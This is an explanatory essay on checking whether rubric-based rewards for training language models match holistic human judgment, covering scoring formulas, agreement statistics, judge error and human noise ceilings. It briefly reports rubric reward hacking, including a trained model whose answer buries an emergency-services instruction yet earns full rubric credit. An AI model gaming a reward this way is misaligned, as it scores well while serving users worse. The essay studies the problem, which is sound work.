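# Validating rubric rewards against holistic human judgment

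## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what there is to validate

A rubric reward is a score for a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers list the criteria that a good answer should meet, have a second language model check the answer against each one, and add up the points. They then train the first model to give answers that score higher. The method suits tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as medical advice, legal questions or long reports. It assumes that the total rises and falls with what a person would think of the answer as a whole, and researchers can test this assumption.

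Reinforcement learning needs such scores. The model under training (the *policy*) writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can supply the score by comparing the result with an answer key or running the code against tests. It can't score advice to a worried parent this way. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this dependence on reliable checks limits this kind of training to tasks with clear-cut outcomes.

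Developers first filled the gap with *reward models*, which they trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Wolfe notes that this takes many comparisons, that the model can learn to reward length or formatting, and that a single overall preference doesn't let developers control which qualities earn the reward. If a company changes its safety rules, it may have to collect its comparisons again, whereas with a rubric it can edit a line.

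*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric grades each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small propositions. The usual reward formulas start from atomic criteria. Sometimes specialists write these criteria, as physicians did for the medical benchmark HealthBench. Sometimes a language model drafts them from a reference answer, as in the training sets for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

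### From criteria to a single number

Each criterion carries a weight: positive for something the answer should contain or do, negative for a mistake it should avoid. The judge (the second language model) reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and returns 1 if the criterion's description holds of the answer and 0 if it does not. For a negative criterion, then, a 1 means that the answer makes the mistake. Writing $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ for the judge's verdict, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

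$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets and the negative criteria that it avoids. The denominator is the sum of all the weights. Both sums use the weights' absolute values, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit that the landlord has kept, and two answers come back.

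| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the tenant to gather the lease, photographs and receipts | 3 | met | unmet |
| Tells the tenant to send the landlord a written demand | 5 | met | met |
| Names the body that hears the claim if the landlord refuses | 4 | met | met |
| Explains which deductions a landlord may make | 3 | met | unmet |
| States a false deadline for the claim | −5 | avoided | avoided |
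| Reward | | 20/20 = 1.00 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

Answer A gets 15 points for the four positive criteria and 5 for avoiding the error. Answer B gets 9 points for the positive criteria and the same 5 for avoiding the error. Training on this reward would push the policy towards answers like A.

A common variant subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive points only, so A scores 15/15 and B scores 9/15, or 0.60. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses this variant, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in clinical advice, describes a version clipped to between 0 and 1 as the standard choice. For a given prompt, the two formulas are straight-line transformations of each other (here, the first equals fifteen times the variant plus five, all over twenty), so they rank any set of answers in the same order. Since training mostly compares answers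 to the same prompt, the choice matters less than it may seem to, but it does matter at the bottom of the scale. An empty answer scores 5/20 under the first formula, for avoiding the false deadline, and 0 under the variant. Clipping also removes the penalty when there are no points to deduct it from, so an answer that meets no criterion and states the false deadline scores 0, the same as an empty one.

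Developers also have to decide how to turn verdicts into scores. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a system that writes long research reports, describes a judge that gives one of three verdicts on each criterion. The developers then convert these to yes or no, giving no credit for a partly satisfied criterion. They trained a dedicated judge because scoring every criterion with a large general model would have taken dozens of calls per report. The judge was the main source of reward in that stage of training, so its interpretation of each criterion directly affected what the system learned.

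### Three faults that look the same from outside

A reader who sees both answers prefers B, even though the rubric scores A six points higher. Answer B opens with the written demand, which is the first thing the tenant has to do. Answer A opens with a long account of lawful deductions and doesn't mention the demand until near the end.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a medical answer from a model trained on a rubric reward. The instruction to call emergency services first appears after 2,165 characters, but a criterion that checks only whether the instruction is present would give the answer full credit.

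One explanation of the tenant case is that the rubric omits or misweights something. The table has no criterion for the order of the advice. Changing the existing weights cannot help, because A meets every criterion that B meets and keeps a perfect score whatever the weights. A new line, "opens with the first step", would reverse the result only if it were worth more than six points, which is more than any other line on the list. Misweighting shows up with a slightly different Answer C, which covers evidence, venue and deductions and avoids the false deadline, but leaves out the written demand. C scores 15/20 and beats B because two 3-point items more than make up for the missing 5-point one, a property of weighted sums that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. If the demand were worth 7 points, B would win by 16 to 15.

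Another explanation is that the judge misread a criterion. Perhaps the rubric's author wanted the answer to tell the tenant clearly to *begin* with a written demand, and the judge gave A the points for a passing mention. Without those points A drops to 15/20, which is still one point above B. No criterion is worth as much as the gap, so one wrong verdict cannot explain the disagreement, but two could. If the judge had also overlooked a remark about photographs in B, the true scores would be 15 for A and 17 for B. It is also not always easy to tell a bad rubric from a bad judge. Dhole and colleagues note that a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" is so open to interpretation that the score depends on which judge reads it. The flaw is in the wording, but it will appear in the data as judge error.

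The remaining possibility is that the reader's verdict is unstable, and that the same reader would choose A next week. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and did so more often when their preference was strong (74%) than when it was slight (59%). The scale had a middle option, so some of the other judgments may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

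Instability of this size limits how closely any rubric can match readers' verdicts. In a simple model, each reader has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability $q$, independently on each occasion. Two sessions then match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so a match rate of 68% gives $q = 0.8$. A rubric that ordered every pair exactly by the settled preferences would still agree with the verdicts of one session only about 80% of the time. Rewriting the rubric to remove the remaining disagreement would only fit it to noise in the verdicts.

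Comparing final scores is not enough to tell the faults apart. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the answers and the rubric fixed and replace the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models, so any change in the score must come from the judge. They also ask strong models which answer is better overall without showing them the rubric. Where these rubric-free judges disagree with strong judges that apply the rubric, the rubric is suspect. The design is sensible, but a rubric-free judge is still a language model, and its verdict is at best a proxy for a human reader's. Detecting an unstable human verdict requires asking the same people again on another day, or asking several people to judge the same answers.

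### Measures of agreement

Studies in this area report their results in a handful of statistics, which are not interchangeable.

*Preference accuracy* applies to pairs of answers to the same prompt where a person has said which is better. It is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher rubric score. Dhole and colleagues write it, for a set $D$ of prompts $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, as

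$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[R(x,y^+) > R(x,y^-)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Coin-flipping would get 50%. The tenant pair counts as a miss, and it would count as exactly the same miss if A had led by one point instead of six. Under this definition a tie is also a miss, which penalises short rubrics, where two answers often land on the same total.

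*Raw agreement* applies to single criteria. It is the share of items that two raters (two people, two judges, or one of each) both mark as met or both mark as unmet. For example, if both raters say "met" on 80 of 100 items and "unmet" on 5, while only the first says "met" on 7 and only the second says "met" on 8, raw agreement is 85%.

That sounds good until one notices how often both raters say "met". A judge that said "met" to everything, without reading anything, would agree with the first rater on 87 of the 100 items. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far the raters got beyond the agreement that their overall rates of yes and no would produce by chance:

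$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a statistical comparison of such measures, gives the calculation for yes-or-no ratings. The first rater says "met" 87 times and the second 88 times, so by chance they would both say "met" on 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.56% of items and both say "unmet" on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56%. That makes $p_e$ 0.7812 and kappa (0.85 − 0.7812)/(1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it is exactly 0 for the judge that always says "met".

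*Macro-F1* handles lopsided data differently, by scoring "met" and "unmet" separately and averaging the two scores equally. The F1 for "met" is twice the number of items both raters call met, divided by the total number of "met" labels the two raters give, which is 160/175, or 0.91. For "unmet" it is 10/25, or 0.40. The average, 0.66, reflects how seldom the raters agree on which items fail, which the 85% agreement rate hides. Mahmoud and colleagues use macro-F1 to compare the models on their panel with human graders.

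The table sets the same example beside one in which the raters split just as often but "met" and "unmet" are about equally common.

| | Mostly "met" | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 80 | 43 |
| Both say unmet | 5 | 42 |
| Split | 7 and 8 | 7 and 8 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports an example of this gap in real data. Language models choosing between pairs of answers had a mean raw agreement of 78% but a Fleiss's kappa of 0.39. Fleiss's kappa is related to Cohen's but can be used with more than two raters.

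A low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that kappa depends on prevalence, meaning how common each verdict is. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains why this can be unfair: two raters may both say "met" most of the time because most of the items really are met, and kappa does not take this into account. Kappas from two rubrics with very different rates of "met" are therefore hard to compare, and a kappa reported without those rates is hard to interpret.

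*Rank correlation* applies when people have ordered or graded several answers. It measures how closely the order of the rubric scores matches the human order, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Suppose the rubric scores rank four answers A, B, C, D and the reader ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six possible pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the differences in rank, gives 0.80. With no ties, tau is preference accuracy over all the pairs, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Both coefficients depend only on order, so they would stay the same if a judge halved every total.

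### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure agreement between two things, and what a high value means depends on what those things are. If they are two raters, or one rater on two days, agreement is evidence of *reliability*, which means that repeated or independent measurements give the same result. *Validity* is whether the measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences and connects it to two kinds of error. Random error scatters results and reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them all in the same direction and reduces validity.

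A judge that credits Answer A for its buried demand in all of a hundred runs is perfectly reliable, but it is wrong every time if the criterion meant something stricter. Averaging over more runs, or adding more judges that make the same mistake, will not reveal the error.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an instrument that is reliable but not valid to a thermometer stuck at one reading, and measures how closely real judges resemble it. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims were harmless, such as a change of register, and left the correct verdict the same. Others changed it, such as widening the population the claim covers or deleting a hedge. Human annotators, not a model, determined the direction of the edits that changed the correct verdict. When seven judges were compared at a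 similar level of steadiness, their verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. This is one narrow task, and judges may do better at checking whether an answer mentions something a rubric explicitly asks for. But the judges here were clearly reliable without being valid, and a study that reported only the 94.5% would have missed this.

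For rubric rewards, the usual evidence of validity is agreement with holistic human judgments. Chehbouni and colleagues class this as *convergent validity*, agreement with another measure of the same thing, and warn that it is only as good as that other measure. Human evaluations of generated text have often used vague instructions and shifting definitions, so two research groups that both report "human judgment" may have asked people different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues' framework also includes *content validity*, or whether a measure covers every relevant side of what it claims to measure. The tenant rubric lacks content validity, and an expert could see this by reading it, without collecting any preferences.

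### Preferences and what users value

Even a stable, carefully elicited preference may differ from what the user cares about, partly because of who is judging. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), large companies employ teams of full-time annotators to label preferences, and some also occasionally show ordinary users two answers and record which one they click. Unlike the annotators, users may have something at stake in the answer, such as a deposit, but they have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the way choices appear on the screen also influences which one people prefer, and that preferences drift with experience.

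Timing is probably the more serious problem. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given during the interaction tracks immediate approval and may miss how people judge an answer later. The tenant preferred B because it was quick and clear. But B leaves out the advice to gather photographs and receipts, and if the landlord contests the claim, the tenant may well wish for A. In that case the rubric, which put A first, would have served the tenant's interests better than the tenant's first verdict did, but preference accuracy would still count the rubric's ranking as an error.

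*RLHS* (2025) gives evidence that the difference can persist after training. It compares models trained on people's immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after they saw a simulated outcome. The first group produced higher immediate satisfaction, but the second did better on later ratings, regret and the measure of true utility. A study that used only the immediate ratings would therefore have picked the wrong models.

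## What theory says a weighted list of criteria can recover

Suppose a person's verdict on two answers is exactly what developers want to capture. We can then use arithmetic alone to work out much about when a weighted list of criteria can reproduce that verdict, and how closely the two can appear to match in a study.

### When one answer leads on everything

For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be 1 if only the first answer meets it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same verdict. (For a negative criterion, "meets" here means "avoids the mistake".) With $w_k$ standing for the size of each weight, the difference between the two rewards is

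$$R_1 - R_2 = \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If no $x_k$ is negative and at least one is positive, the difference is positive for any positive weights. The first answer then *dominates* the second. If some $x_k$ are positive and others are negative, the result depends on the weights, and either answer can be made to win by putting nearly all the weight on a criterion where it leads.

In the tenant example, Answer A dominates B. Answer C leaves out the written demand, so its ranking against B depends on whether that criterion is worth 5 points or 7, and the text of the criteria gives no reason to prefer either weight.

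Longer rubrics tend to leave more pairs in which each answer wins on some criteria. If two answers differ on $m$ criteria, and each difference is independently and equally likely to favour either answer, all of them favour the same answer with probability $2^{1-m}$, which is 1/2 for two differences and 1/16 for five. Real differences are less random, since a careful answer usually does better on several criteria at once.

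Dominance also assumes that meeting a criterion never makes an answer worse. A rubric for a parent's question about a fever might have one line for giving the adult dose of a drug and another for warning that children need less. A doctor would prefer an answer with neither to one with only the dose, but any positive weights on these two lines rank the dose-only answer higher. The rubric writer would have to merge the lines or add a penalty for giving the dose without the warning.

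### Winners that the rubric leaves open

A rubric reward with numeric weights makes its trade-offs explicit, but a judge that must choose the better answer using unweighted criteria has to get the trade-offs from outside the rubric. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term *silent value completion* for cases where the rubric leaves the winner open and the judge names one without stating the extra premise.

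To determine whether a rubric picks a winner, they compute the smallest and largest values of $\sum_k w_k x_k$ over all the weightings its author would allow. The first answer wins only if the smallest value is above zero. If the tenant rubric's author allows anything from 5 to 8 points for the written demand and fixes the other weights, B's lead over C ranges from −1 to +2, so the rubric doesn't decide between them. Raising the minimum to 7 makes B the winner. Narrowing the set of allowed weightings can decide more pairs but never reverses a decided one, because a result that holds for every weighting in a set also holds for every weighting in a subset.

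Pan and colleagues then built TradeoffBench, a test of small tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails on each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Among 4,200 pairs, one answer dominates in 2,566, the two are equal in 289, and each is better on at least one criterion in the remaining 1,345. In the main condition, the judges received the correct comparison on every criterion, so they didn't have to read any answers. They also received an instruction to name a winner only when one answer dominated, and to use no weights, priorities or majority vote.

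Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every dominated and every equal pair correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they still named winners at rates from 9% to 81%. GLM-4-9B had the highest rate, much of it due to position bias. When the researchers swapped the two answers, it chose the same position both times on 766 pairs, and so chose a different answer each time. Across all the models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them favored the answer that led on more criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden deciding by majority vote.

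Reasoning nearly removed the problem in this simplified setting, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgments by three models. With real text, the result depended on the instructions. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. Under the explicit rule, it named no winners. When the prompt left the trade-off unspecified, it named a winner in 176 of 400 showings, 119 of them with no stated premise. The answer format changed along with the instruction, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Naming a winner is also a reasonable response to a request for one, but the developer can't tell from those 119 verdicts which quality the judge traded for which.

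A stated rule helps only if the verdicts on the criteria are right. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall. On 23 pairs, all four people agreed that each answer was better on at least one criterion, so neither dominated. Pan and colleagues gave these pairs to four reasoning models with the explicit dominance rule, and all four models still named winners, from 16 of 45 valid verdicts for GPT-6.1-sol to 25 of 29 for Qwen3.5-9B. In every case the winner did dominate according to the model's own verdicts on the criteria, so the models had applied the rule correctly, but to verdicts that differed from the people's.

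The same thing happens with no model involved. When Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to a MultiPref rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, it contradicted the preference in 28.8%. The 0.6% figure probably makes the rule look better than it is, since someone who already prefers an answer may score it higher on every criterion. The 28.8% figure is more relevant to rubric rewards, because their criterion scores never come from the user.

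When the same person gives the scores and the overall preference, simple weights can recover most of the preferences. HUMAINE is a larger set of human comparisons with four criteria and an overall winner. Dominance decided 78.0% of its 30,425 test comparisons and disagreed with 0.9% of the overall preferences. Pan and colleagues then allowed any weights between 0.2 and 0.4, which also decides pairs where one answer leads on three criteria and trails on the fourth. This added 756 pairs, with 3.9% disagreement. On MultiPref, they inferred each rater's permissible weights from up to four of that rater's earlier choices. These weights predicted the wrong winner in 15.1% of the newly decided pairs, though there were only 106 such pairs. The weights matter mostly for a minority of pairs, and a weighted sum is most likely to be wrong on those pairs.

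### The ceiling that human noise sets

The model that gave the 80% limit for a reader judging twice also works for two different people. If each rater independently matches a consensus verdict with probability $q = 0.8$, they agree with each other 68% of the time, and a perfect judge agrees with either of them 80% of the time. Both figures are cases of a general formula, with $p = q$ for a second rater and $p = 1$ for a perfect judge. A judge that matches the consensus with probability $p$ agrees with one rater when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

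$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (2p-1)(2q-1)\right]$$

In this model, a judge at 68% does as well as another person, but the ceiling is twelve points higher. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) also argue, using simulations, that agreement between people is not the ceiling, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Papers often describe it as the ceiling for a judge, and *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), which validates a judge of meeting summaries against two annotators, does so explicitly.

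Comparing the judge with a panel raises the limit on its accuracy further. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that the most accurate possible judge is the one that predicts the annotators' majority vote. With independent raters at $q = 0.8$, the majority of three matches the consensus 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. A preference accuracy of 78% is therefore close to the limit for single raters but well below the limit for a panel of five.

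*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, reports that its judge agreed with people on 82.6% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while people agreed with each other on 79.3%. With these numbers, the formula gives $q$ of about 0.88 for the people and $p$ of about 0.93 for the judge. But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before labeling. If that evidence swayed them, their mistakes were not independent of the judge's, and the 0.93 is too high.

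Raters' errors may not be independent even when they work separately, because some pairs are easier than others. If every rater matches the consensus on half the pairs and each matches it 60% of the time on the rest, the average is still 80% and a perfect judge still scores 80%. But two raters now agree on 76% of pairs, and putting that figure into the simple model would give a ceiling of 86%. Shared tastes are a bigger problem, because if the raters all overrate confident prose, a judge with the same weakness can score higher against them than a perfect judge would.

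A more cautious bound drops the assumption of independence. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes only that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right as when the other is wrong. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is at least the product of their accuracies. For a large panel with 68% agreement between pairs, the average accuracy is then at most $\sqrt{0.68}$, or 82%. Annotators who share a bias may be far below this limit.

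There may also be no consensus to match. Suppose 80% of tenants always want the brief answer and 20% always want the thorough one. Two tenants picked at random agree 68% of the time, and the best single ranking satisfies 80% of them. These are the same figures that noise produced, but here nobody made a mistake. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all such variation as noise. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, because noisy raters change their answers and these tenants would not. Hashimoto, Bernstein and their co-authors estimate each annotator's self-consistency to separate stable opinions from noise.

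### How the judge's errors blur small differences

Now suppose that the rubric and its weights are right, but the judge makes occasional mistakes. One answer truly meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and the other meets six. Each of the judge's twenty verdicts independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. This rate is realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites rates of 10.3% for false positives and 6.8% for false negatives for one weak judge on medical rubrics.

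An error shrinks the better answer's lead if it falls on one of the seven criteria that answer meets or one of the four the other answer fails. An error on any of the other nine judgments widens the lead. If $a$ is the number of errors among those eleven judgments and $b$ the number among the nine, the measured lead is $1 - a + b$. The better answer scores higher when $a \le b$, and the two answers tie when $a = b + 1$. Summing the binomial probabilities gives the right order 60.1% of the time, a tie 24.4% and the wrong order 15.5%. A normal approximation, with mean 0.8 and variance 1.8, gives 59%, 25% and 17%.

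Only the size of the true lead matters here, so totals of 3 and 2 would give the same result as 7 and 6. Wider leads are much safer:

| True lead, out of ten criteria | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 2 | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 2% |

A judge can do better on pairs of answers than on single criteria because a few errors won't reverse a large difference in score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of members of the research team. Weighted agreement on criteria was 90.9%, but GPT-4o and the team members preferred the same answer in 96.0% of 50 pairs. The dataset deliberately includes answers that meet every criterion and answers that score 3 or less out of 10, so many of its pairs differ widely in score. A policy late in training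 may produce answers that differ by a point or less, and the 96% would not carry over to those.

Errors are rarely independent, and their effect depends on what they share. Suppose the better answer meets seven of the ten criteria, the other meets six of those seven, and whenever the judge gets a criterion wrong, it does so for both answers. Mistakes on the nine criteria where the answers truly match cancel out. Only a mistake on the tenth can reverse the order, so a judge that is right on each criterion 90% of the time also ranks the answers correctly 90% of the time. Errors that repeat across answers therefore do less harm than independent errors at the same rate.

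Errors that run in one direction within a single answer are worse. A fluent answer may get the benefit of the doubt on every line. If the errors on any two criteria of the same answer have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a total over $n$ criteria with error rate $\varepsilon$ is

$$n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and ten criteria, the variance is 2.8 times its value under independence. By the normal approximation, the one-point lead now holds 55% of the time and reverses 28% of the time.

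Correlation between errors also limits how much a longer rubric can help. Suppose the true lead stays at a tenth of the total as the number of criteria grows. The ranking becomes almost certain to be right if the errors are independent, but its chance of being right levels off at about 66% if their correlation is 0.2. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that adding criteria keeps reducing the error if the criteria themselves are uncorrelated and each carries some information about human preference. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes one way rubric writers create the correlation by accident. When one criterion depends logically on another, a mistake on the earlier one spreads to the later one, and the answer loses points twice.

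Some judges score each criterion between 0 and 1, which adds another distortion. If a judge separates "met" from "unmet" by 0.9 on one criterion and by 0.4 on another, the first counts for more than its written weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds markedly more ranking errors on pairs where this imbalance works against the better answer, and no errors where the imbalance was zero.

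### Kinds of validity, and attempts to compute them

All of this assumes that the criteria are the right ones. Psychometrics, the study of tests and questionnaires as measuring instruments, splits that question into three kinds of validity. Content validity, which the tenant rubric lacked, also requires leaving out what is irrelevant. *Criterion validity* is how well the scores agree with an outside standard, such as later job performance for a hiring test. "Criterion" here means that outside standard, not a line of a rubric. *Construct validity* is whether the scores behave as they should if they reflected the underlying quality, which includes staying unrelated to things like length. Preference accuracy is evidence of criterion validity. It is little evidence that a rubric works for the right reasons, because a rubric that rewarded length would accurately predict the preferences of readers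 who like long answers.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, turn several of these ideas into numbers that a developer can compute before anyone scores an answer. They begin with the *content validity ratio*, which Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and with $n_e$ votes in favour the ratio is

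$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five experts, a criterion's ratio is 1 if all five call it essential, 0.2 if three do and −0.2 if two do. Aich and colleagues treat criteria with ratios above zero as the core of the rubric. They check whether criteria with higher ratios get larger weights, and they compute how much of the score an answer could keep after failing a core criterion. In the tenant rubric, if a panel found that only the written demand, the venue and the evidence were essential, an answer could leave out the evidence and still keep 17 of 20 points.

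Other checks come closer to testing construct validity. The panel proposes objectives for the task and rates each criterion against them, which shows how much of the weight falls on side issues and which objectives the rubric neglects. The researchers also mix in decoys, such as generic statements about quality or criteria from a neighbouring field. A sound rubric's own criteria should score clearly higher than the decoys.

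Aich and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to real faults by damaging 60 rubrics written by human experts in known ways, producing 720 altered versions. They deleted, merged or duplicated criteria, or replaced them with rules that keywords could satisfy. A simple classifier using 17 of the measures identified which of eight kinds of damage a rubric had suffered 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to name the fault directly. The comparison favours the classifier because it worked from the change between each damaged rubric and its original, whereas the language model saw one rubric at a time and also had to recognise intact ones.

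The measures do not catch every flaw in a rubric. Merging separate criteria into one makes a rubric harder to score consistently, but it raised the average relevance of the criteria because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A developer who optimized for that average would end up with fewer and vaguer criteria. When the researchers moved weight away from the core criteria without changing any wording, 16 of the 17 measures did not change, so weights need separate checks.

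Chance could explain their finding that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score this way put more weight on the less essential criteria. The correlation between weight and ratio averaged only 0.195, and the rubrics had about fifteen criteria each. A rank correlation over fifteen items varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 0.27, so about eleven of the 48 correlations would fall below zero even if every rubric's weights were equally good.

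A more basic objection is that no expert voted. GPT-5.5 wrote five one-line profiles for each task, including a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist for a review of ambulance records, and then voted in each role. Real experts wrote the rubrics, so when their weights disagree with the panel's votes, the panel could just as well be wrong. Five roles played by one model are also not five independent opinions. If they share the model's misconceptions, their errors are correlated and a unanimous vote may carry little more information than a single one.

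Aich and colleagues repeated part of the work with three models from other companies, and the content validity ratio again fell sharply for three kinds of damage, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. But the repeat doesn't show whether any of the models votes as a cardiologist would, and it didn't cover the claim about weights. According to *Principled Personas* (2025), even the modest expectation that an expert persona should not make a model worse at a task needs testing.

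Two studies that compare language models with people show what such a test could look like. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), graduate psychology students rated the items of a personality test, and the researchers used those ratings as the baseline for judging language models. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) compares analyses by experts played by a model with those of human clinicians, and two of its evaluators did not know that any of the analyses came from a model. An equivalent test for rubrics would have practising specialists vote on the same criteria as the personas and measure how often the two groups agree.

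## Experiments in which the same experts score rubrics and state preferences

Having specialists vote on criteria would show whether a rubric contains the right ones. To test whether the rubric's total score matches their overall judgment, researchers can have the same specialists score answers with the rubric and also say which of two answers is better. If the two methods disagree, someone still has to decide which one is wrong, a problem examiners argued about long before language models existed.

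### Marking and comparing in education

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave comparison its mathematics in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). One of his examples is judging handwriting for excellence. Each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called the *discriminal process*, and the specimen with the stronger reaction on that occasion wins. Reactions vary from one occasion to the next, so a slightly worse specimen sometimes wins. If specimen 1 beats specimen 2 in a proportion $p$ of comparisons, the distance between them on the scale of excellence is

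$$S_1 - S_2 = z(p)\,\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with area $p$ below it, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the two reactions, and $r$ is their correlation. Taking the square root as the unit, a specimen that wins 67% of the time is 0.44 units ahead, and one that wins 54% of the time is 0.10 ahead.

In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that these comparisons have no objective standard of correctness and that the proportions only show how many judgments were similar; he did not claim that the winner is better.

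*Let's stop marking exams* (Pollitt, 2004) proposed comparing exam scripts instead of marking them. Whitehouse and Pollitt later summarised its argument: an overall judgment is sometimes better than a sum of many "micro-judgements" on separate questions. For *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), they had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and they reported a reliability of 0.97 for the resulting order. The procedure is "adaptive" because an algorithm picks each new pair using the results so far. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to challenge this procedure in 2015, so the 0.97 should be treated with some caution.

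*Abolishing marksism and rescuing validity* suggests that there could hardly be stronger evidence of validity than many judges agreeing on which piece of work is better. This seems too strong, since judges who share a bias also agree.

Comparison is also hard to scale. *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, from the English exam board AQA, reports that one English exam in 2019 had over 500,000 students and over a million scripts, with each examiner marking about four scripts an hour. Comparing every script ten times would take five million judgments. AQA thinks a switch is probably impractical, but its *Comparative Judgement* reports that the method worked well for checking that grade boundaries in two exam series were at similar standards.

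*JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, reviews the arguments for and against rubrics. The case for them is partly practical. A rubric records a reason for each score, keeps raters to the same dimensions, and can be applied to a single answer with nothing to compare it to. But the study cites D. Royce Sadler's 2009 paper on preset criteria for the concern that such criteria miss qualities experienced readers recognise but can't list in advance. It also notes the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores on individual criteria.

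### Thirty legal tasks and a constructed order

*JudgmentBench* applies rubric scoring and preference judgments to the same material. It uses generated answers that were intended to differ in quality and measures how well each method recovers the intended order. Treating either method's results as the truth would have meant that the other could at best tie. Court outcomes would be no better as a standard, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

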